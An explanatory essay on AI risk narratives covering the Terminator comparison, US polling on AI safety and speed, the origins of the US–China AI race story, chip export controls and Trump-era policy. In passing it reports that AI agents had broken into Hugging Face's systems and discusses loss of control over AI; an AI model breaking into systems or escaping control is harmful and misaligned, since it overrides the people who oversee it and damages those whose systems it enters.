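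The Skynet comparison misleads people who use it to dismiss the risk as much as those who use it to warn. Control could be lost in many ways, so loss of control in general is more likely than any particular version of it, and showing that the film is far-fetched doesn't rule out the other versions. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who wanted to corrupt the debate could hardly do better than to make everyone start by refuting *Terminator*. The film also presents the subject as a war between two sides, which shifts attention to who would win.

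Russell said in his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures that he had tried and failed to persuade journalists to stop illustrating articles about autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator. The image makes such weapons look like science fiction, when armies could already buy them. It also suggests that the danger is machines becoming conscious and hating people, when it may be cheap weapons that do exactly what their owners want.

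Others reject the fear itself. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His comparison assumes the problem is very far away, which is less convincing now that AI agents do a day's skilled work and have broken into a real company's systems. LeCun's argument about the wish to dominate depends less on the date, but it does not rule out the danger in the coffee robot example.

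Other critics think talk of doomsday helps the companies that engage in it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people who can prevent it, which justifies huge investment and light regulation. Meanwhile, the discussion leaves out the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. O'Sullivan sees the contest with China as part of the same rhetoric. If the Chinese would otherwise build dangerous AI first, "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". Bareis and colleagues also want to shift attention from the worst imaginable outcome to how companies and institutions use AI now.

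A warning can be true even if the people spreading it have an interest in doing so, and several of them, including Russell, are asking for stricter regulation. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim that doomsday talk crowds out other worries. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This rebuts the critics' claim about the public but leaves open whether lawmakers and funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem for the other.

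The main defence of the comparison is that a story can help people imagine a risk. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* makes this case for the Terminator's killer robots. President Reagan's question about *WarGames* is a better example than any response to Skynet, because he treated the film as a reason to ask an expert, not as an answer. An experiment by Markus Appel and colleagues also offers some support. Volunteers who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer, though not necessarily accurate, understanding of such machines than those who watched a different film.

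### What science fiction does to opinion

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, notes in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that scholars have asserted a link between popular stories and policy more often than they have observed one. Carpenter studied the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which supporters of the ban call "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaign of scaremongering. In an early survey, Carpenter found that calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference to whether people supported a ban.

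Carpenter and Kevin Young then ran a fuller experiment, published in 2018, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, to remind them of robots in films, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so after the reminder.

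Young and Carpenter infer that most Americans dislike these weapons because of what the weapons do. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. But the experiment cannot rule out that films influence opinion more slowly. Almost every adult in America already knows the Terminator, so a reminder may add little to an impression formed years ago, and researchers cannot recruit a comparison group that grew up without such films. The result for heavy viewers is also hard to interpret, since people who seek out robot films may already have held different views.

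Mentioning rival countries seems to affect public opinion more than mentioning robots. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, reports in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support for autonomous weapons rises when a question presents them as necessary. His experiments sometimes presented them as necessary because other countries were developing them, which is also the usual argument for racing.

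In *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about their views of AI. When asked what AI was, 42 percent gave a plausible definition and 25 percent said it meant robots. The researchers then presented four hopeful and four fearful visions of AI. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, excited more people than they worried. The vision of AI becoming more powerful than humans was among the best known, though the survey could not show that people had learned it from films.

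The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had warned a year earlier in *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* that popular stories focus on machines in human form and tend to be either utopian or disastrous. It feared that this would draw public debate and regulation away from less visible problems. These conclusions are informed judgements drawn from workshops with experts, not measurements of the stories' effects.

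### How worried are Americans?

By 2026 few Americans needed a film to make them uneasy about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views in every one. The size of the gap depends heavily on which answers people can choose. Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did, while 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. The share of optimists is nearly four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll, mostly because it asked a different question.

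In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked the question closest to Skynet: how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The combined 73 percent measures worry, not belief that the event is likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about extinction. The answers also don't show whether people had in mind a rebellious machine, a war, or a virus designed with AI's help. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already reported concern about the military's use of AI.

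Views on the pace of AI vary less with the wording. In a late September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while only 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent in February, with 2 percent saying too slowly. Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose, and it seems to have drawn people mainly from answers other than "too fast." In a May YouGov (2026) poll, 71 percent said too fast.

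Fear of AI is not universal. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China said products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Chinese respondents may also be wary of criticising a technology their government promotes.

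### Safety, speed and China

Politicians who oppose strict rules for AI often say that such rules would let China take the lead. Whether Americans agree depends on whether pollsters ask only about the lead or ask them to choose between it and something else they value.

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI when surveys ask about leadership by itself. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win, but a rating of 6 is weak support for that conclusion. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which used verbal ratings instead of numbers, found that 43 percent called American leadership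 extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers that has an interest in restricting AI.

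People also favour caution when asked to choose between safety and speed. In a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in technology, 80 percent preferred to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed. Neither option mentioned China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 voters in December 2025 that described the fast option as a way to stay ahead of countries like China. About 20 percent chose that option, and about 80 percent still preferred care. The mention of China may not account for the whole difference in support for speed, because Gallup also offered an "unsure" answer, which 11 percent took.

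An earlier survey by America's New Majority Project, which has ties to the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, offers a cleaner comparison because the same people answered the question twice. After they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, support for developing it as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, but half still wanted limits. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 voters by the polling firm Change Research that made the trade-off explicit. A majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In the firm's 2025 survey, a majority had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

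Supporters of regulation can get the answers they want too. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI. The institute campaigns for AI safety, and it used an online panel that anyone can join, which is less reliable than a random sample. It also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement that mentions no drawbacks, and few people would say they oppose an off switch. In the same survey, a temporary ban on more powerful AI won 63 percent support when the only other choice was no regulation, but 21 percent when the other choice was mandatory safety standards.

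In a June Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent of respondents said China was more advanced in AI than the United States, three times as many as said the opposite. A third were not sure.

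## Where did the story of a US–China AI race come from?

The belief that America must beat China in AI arose more than thirty years after *The Terminator* came out. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote in 2018 that a Google search for "AI arms race" gave more than 50,000 results, compared with fewer than 300 before 2016. Some of the first people to use the phrase wanted to prevent such a race. In a 2015 open letter, leading AI scientists wrote that starting "a military AI arms race is a bad idea".

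Since then, the race narrative, the idea that AI development is a contest one country must win, has become widely accepted in Washington. Politicians and executives have used it to argue for military spending and export controls and against regulation, and at other times to argue for the reverse of some of these policies.

### Beijing's plan and the reaction to it

American fears of losing to China began in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That July, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth about $150 billion. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's aim to "firmly seize the strategic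 initiative" in international competition over AI. It also mentions that the planners admitted China lacked high-end chips.

*A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) recounts that some Americans took the plan as the start of a new technological contest. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the Pentagon, and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the contest with or above the space race. In November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a security conference that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes him in its timeline *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*.

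Schmidt's dates match the deadlines in the Chinese plan, so he was assuming that China would meet its targets. China had not overtaken the United States by 2025. As Tuquero reported in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (2026), experts still put the United States ahead in January 2026, though only by a few months.

The most quoted line about the race came from Russian President Vladimir Putin, who told students on 1 September 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly on the technology and that Russia would share what it learned, but few people quote that part. Three days later Elon Musk wrote that national competition over AI would probably cause a third world war. Russia has none of the leading AI companies, and Americans who cite Putin's remark are usually talking about China.

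### Companies take up the story

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the US Senate because a consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told the senators that if they restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, the country would "fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes, which a press photographer captured, included a reply to any proposal to break up the company. The law professor Gilad Abiri quotes it in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025): American technology companies were a "key asset for America", and a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. Two years earlier Zuckerberg had been courting the Chinese government, which blocks Facebook.

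Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, made the same case against antitrust law in 2019, saying that nobody was going to break up China's giants. In September 2021, twelve former security officials signed a letter warning that antitrust bills in Congress would help China. Within a week or so, reporters revealed that all twelve had ties to large technology companies. That July, President Joe Biden had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, in an order stating that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Neither side showed whether large firms or many small ones make a country stronger in AI. Biden's order is therefore better described as a rival theory, though AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* considers it a clear refutation of the industry's argument.

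Companies that sell to the military used the story to ask for larger budgets. Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, argued that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Transformer reports that both companies won large contracts. But Scale received its $249 million contract in 2022, the year before Wang testified, so his testimony does not explain that contract.

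### Chips as a chokepoint

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018. Schmidt chaired it, Robert Work was vice-chair, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

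On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. He was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Earlier controls had mostly named individual companies, such as Huawei. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats the October 2022 rules as the decisive change because they targeted computing power, which every developer of advanced AI needs.

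The ban covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with a chip for China called the A800, which calculated as fast as its banned A100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department replaced the data-exchange limit with stricter limits based on processing power, so Nvidia designed another chip for China, the much slower H20. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended controls to most of the world and capped the number of advanced chips many countries could buy.

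Officials publicly justified the 2022 controls by pointing to China's weapons programmes and its surveillance of its own citizens. Some of the people who designed the controls were also thinking about AGI. Transformer, citing the magazine *WIRED*, names the White House advisers Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, and Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford and worked for the national security commission. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more people in the administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Two Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials mentioned other worries about AI in public but privately judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning.

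People who all want America to lead disagree about whether the controls have worked. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, calls computing power China's main chokepoint. He cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. He also notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named the chip shortage as their main constraint.

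According to Phenomenal World (2025), however, the controls may well have pushed Chinese companies to innovate instead of holding them back. *U.S. Technological Containment* describes higher costs and more uncertainty for Chinese developers, who then learned to build models that need less computing power. Controls can therefore slow a rival at first but make it more efficient later, and which effect matters more depends on how soon the race is supposed to end.

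### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published an annual report whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every kind of thinking. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI and data-centre companies, and to give AI projects the Pentagon's highest priority for scarce supplies.

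The journalist Garrison Lovely found little evidence in the report that Beijing was running such a programme itself. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who promoted the idea most visibly, advised Karp at Palantir and later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration.

Sam Altman of OpenAI had used the same comparison seven years earlier. According to *The New Yorker*, he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials concluded it was a sales pitch. In November 2025 President Donald Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI for research, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's stated purpose is scientific discovery, not AGI.

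The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for those who cite it. American scientists began it because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The Americans kept working on their bomb even after Allied investigators learned from captured papers, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one.

### Winning by selling

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the day he returned to office in January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. The next day, Wang told the new president in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump agreed with Biden that there was a race, but several of Trump's advisers defined winning differently.

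Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction". If AGI is not imminent, there is less reason to deny China chips for a few critical years. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, said winning would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which includes chips, models and software. On this view, selling American chips to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American suppliers, while refusing to sell gives them a reason to help Huawei.

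In May 2025 the administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule days before companies had to comply with it. NTD's *The Hidden Front in the US–China AI Race* reports the administration's stated reasons, that the rule would burden American companies and insult the countries it placed in a second tier. An analyst it quotes says America would lose its lead by selling the machines that make chips, but not by selling the chips themselves.

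The administration changed its policy on chip sales to China itself more than once. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, its second most powerful chip and far better than the H20, and that the United States would receive a quarter of the proceeds.

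The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, calls for both exporting complete packages of American AI to friendly countries and tightening export controls, through stricter enforcement on chips and by closing gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment. At home, the White House wanted to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres, steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. The plan also promised research into making AI easier to understand and control, which critics seldom mention.

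People who accept that there is a race still disagree over chips. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* calls the race "America's to lose" and argues that attempts to slow China are likely to backfire. It was published by American Global Strategies, a consultancy founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien. Feith accepts the same rivalry but concludes that the lead will last only if the government protects it.

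They are similarly divided over immigration. In 2021 three Republican senators proposed barring Chinese citizens from graduate study in science and technology at American universities, to keep American research from being taken back to China. A year later Schmidt and the Harvard professor Graham Allison urged Biden to recruit foreign talent on a large scale, also to compete with China.

People sometimes use the race to argue both for and against regulating AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that the race gives companies a reason to demand freedom from rules. But it also makes AI a matter of national security, which gives the government a reason to review and license American models before anyone can use them. When companies keep telling officials that AI will decide the fate of nations, they also give those officials a reason to control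 it.

### State laws and the China argument

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security.

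The following year Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. A technology trade group called this moratorium "important in the race against China", Lawfare reports, and advertisements made the same point. The House approved a version in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many of the senators who voted to remove it also talk about beating China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, has warned that if America falls behind on AI it will "fall behind everywhere".

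That November, Trump again called for a single federal standard in place of state rules. He argued in a social media post, described in International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*, that China would otherwise catch up. In December he signed an order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

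By September 2026, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Trump answered calls for restraint mainly by talking about China. The headline of Bolt's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) sums up his position as "Whoever Wins AI, Wins". On 13 September he conceded some regulation was necessary, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He offered no details, said he did not want to give up America's edge over China, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

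On 14 September Trump posted that the idea of AI seizing control of the world and wiping out humanity was "a HOAX" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). He called attempts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" and considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. A week later he assured people that robots would not attack them any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026), though few of the researchers who worry about loss of control expect them to.

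Trump has also used the race to explain opposition to data centres. In an undated excerpt in Grabien's *Trump*, he says that a lot of people think the opposition is "China-oriented" and that China is spending heavily to promote it because America is winning. He offers no evidence for this there. China may well run such campaigns, but many towns resist data centres because of their demand for electricity and water, and residents have reason to object to a large industrial site next door.

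On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November, so laws still covered the same systems. The same day, leading companies signed voluntary commitments with the president. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who still used the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY" (quoted in De La Garza, *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*, 2026).

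The new name makes arguments about risk harder to follow. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for machines that nobody has built yet. People who use the official vocabulary can now mistake a proposal to ban those machines for a proposal to ban ordinary software such as spam filters.

In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Commentators noticed the change in tone from September, but his position had changed less, since he had already accepted some regulation on the same condition on 13 September. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

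### Who promotes the race, and why

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, Liu, Snell and Hashim, examines the companies' part in this history. It follows what executives said in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and compares this with the policies their companies wanted. It also traces money and careers. Sacks, Krishnan and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, all came to the White House from overlapping circles of investors and AI companies. One of the study's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the study.

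When the administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for the text and images it uses in training. The American Edge Project, a lobby group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads about the race while opposing state AI laws. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour its agenda and to oppose policies that would help China lead.

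Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, calling the idea that China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

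This method shows that companies benefit from the race narrative and repeat it, but it shows less clearly how much difference they made. We cannot tell from companies' statements about China what Congress would have done if they had kept quiet, and the veto of SB 1047 and the defeat of the moratorium show that the China argument does not decide every policy outcome. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, comes closer to showing influence. Industry witnesses often linked light regulation with American values and rivalry with China, and several senators then made the same link. But the senators may have held these views already.

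The study's own funding also makes it harder to judge the race narrative by who pays for it, because the same foundation has funded some of its promoters and some of its critics. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that the article lists among those who shaped Biden's strategy of containing China, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Transformer discloses most of this.

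Abiri focuses more on how the narrative affects regulation. He calls this effect the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows companies down, and a faster country is safer overall, and he rejects all three assumptions. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. On the third, he argues that AI without safeguards would help hostile states spread propaganda and help terrorists make biological weapons.

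His evidence is strongest on how quickly capabilities spread. But the data showing a narrowing gap come from a website where users compare chatbots' answers, so they are of little use for judging military systems or a possible intelligence explosion. His evidence on regulation comes largely from environmental rules for older industries, and a safety test that delays a model by three months might be a bigger burden in AI, which changes every month, than a similar delay would be in those industries.

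Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, finds a similar pattern in China. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a proposal to license every generative AI service in advance, partly to help domestic companies, but they kept strict political censorship. He admits the evidence from Beijing is more circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

Kerry McInerney, a scholar of race and technology, objects to the language of an AI race. In a 2024 article, McInerney coined the term "Yellow Techno-Peril" for the way American talk of such a race revives old fears that Asia will overrun the West. One of McInerney's examples is from 2019, when Craig Smith, who hosted the national security commission's podcast, traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and described Chinese citizens as docile. Another is from July 2023, when an American general, Richard Moore, suggested that his country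 would use military AI more ethically because it was a "Judeo-Christian society".

Defenders of such rhetoric can answer that they fear the Communist Party, not Chinese people. McInerney's best reply is to point to the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s, when Japan was a democracy and an ally. In 1982, two white car workers in Detroit who blamed Japanese competition for lost jobs beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death. A more recent example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

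McInerney collected articles through news alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and picked out the relevant ones, so the paper cannot show how common racial language is in American writing about AI. McInerney also deliberately leaves aside what China is doing with AI. A warning about the Chinese military can be accurate even if some of the people repeating it are prejudiced, but their prejudice could lead them to suspect the wrong people.

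### When interested speakers are right

The same reply applies to financial motives. Nvidia earns more if Washington believes selling chips wins the race, but the claim that export controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei could still be correct. Anthropic supports tight controls, which hurt its Chinese competitors, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to believe what he says about the danger of authoritarian AI. Even Transformer grants that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

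Several of the people who most shaped policy had little to gain commercially. Matheny had spent years studying how humanity might destroy itself before he worked on chip controls. Those controls, the government's main response to the race, also cost Nvidia, one of America's most valuable companies, billions of dollars in sales, and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted making them stricter. These facts are hard to explain if companies invented the race for profit.

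It can be hard to tell whether someone warns of a race out of conviction or self-interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay in 2024 warning that the free world's survival was at stake, and then started an investment fund that buys shares in chipmakers, energy companies and data centres. The fund gives him a reason to promote the race, but it also suggests that he believed his own forecast enough to bet on it.

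During the Cold War, some American warnings about Soviet weapons were wrong and others were right. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building them, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. In 1980 American officials accused the Soviet Union of causing an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk through secret work on biological weapons. The Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

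## Are the two states racing, and toward what?

The United States and China compete for the best AI models and the chips to run them, and both want AI in their armed forces and throughout their economies. Some people in each country also want superintelligence. The evidence that the two governments are racing is strongest for chips and weakest for superintelligence, which is the race people usually mean when they invoke Skynet.

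Analysts at the think tank CNAS describe the competition differently. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a CNAS paper, calls the contest for dominance "unavoidably already underway" and says many decision-makers in both countries believe they are in a struggle for advantage. Paul Scharre, a CNAS vice president, says the military competition is "clearly not an arms race". Both can be right, because the paper is describing officials' beliefs while Scharre is talking about spending.

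### Superintelligence

China's most comprehensive AI strategy is the "AI+" initiative, which the State Council (2025) set out in August. It promotes AI in science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. Transformer points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It resembles "Internet+", a 2015 plan for bringing existing industries online, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change.

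China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, includes artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a list of technologies, with the instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. But Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

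Whether the plan mentions AGI depends on the translation. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), is the usual equivalent of "AGI", but *tongyong* means "general-purpose". A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation and that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Chinese engineers also use it for the kind of machine OpenAI hopes to build, so the term alone does not settle what the planners meant. The verb "explore" is better evidence because it comes with no target or deadline, whereas AI+ sets numerical targets for adoption.

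Some Chinese executives are much more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a step towards superintelligence.

Chinese developers have had less money than their American rivals. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Investors have since become keener on them. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed on the stock market in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. That is more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, a price that makes sense only if investors expect enormous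 growth.

Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will get there. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Zhu still takes the competition seriously, and in 2023, as a member of a national advisory body, urged China to treat general AI like "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. The Five-Year Plan gives general AI only half a sentence, which falls well short of what Zhu urged.

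Beijing could be hiding a larger effort, just as Washington hid the Manhattan Project. But such a project would probably need a huge amount of computing power, and Transformer finds no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise it. Analysts who study satellite images of Chinese data centres have found nothing close to the size of the largest American ones. This evidence would be weaker if someone discovered how to build AGI with far fewer chips.

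The American government has no publicly known project to build superintelligence either, although a congressional commission recommended one for AGI in 2024. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to form a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and rivals' progress towards it. American companies, however, are openly trying to build superintelligence, and Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. The race to superintelligence is therefore between companies, most of them American, and there is little evidence that either state has its own project to build it.

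### The gap between the models

American models are still the best, but estimates of their lead vary with the method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 percent. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. Stanford's earlier figure was lower, so China Daily was either rounding or using a different measure.

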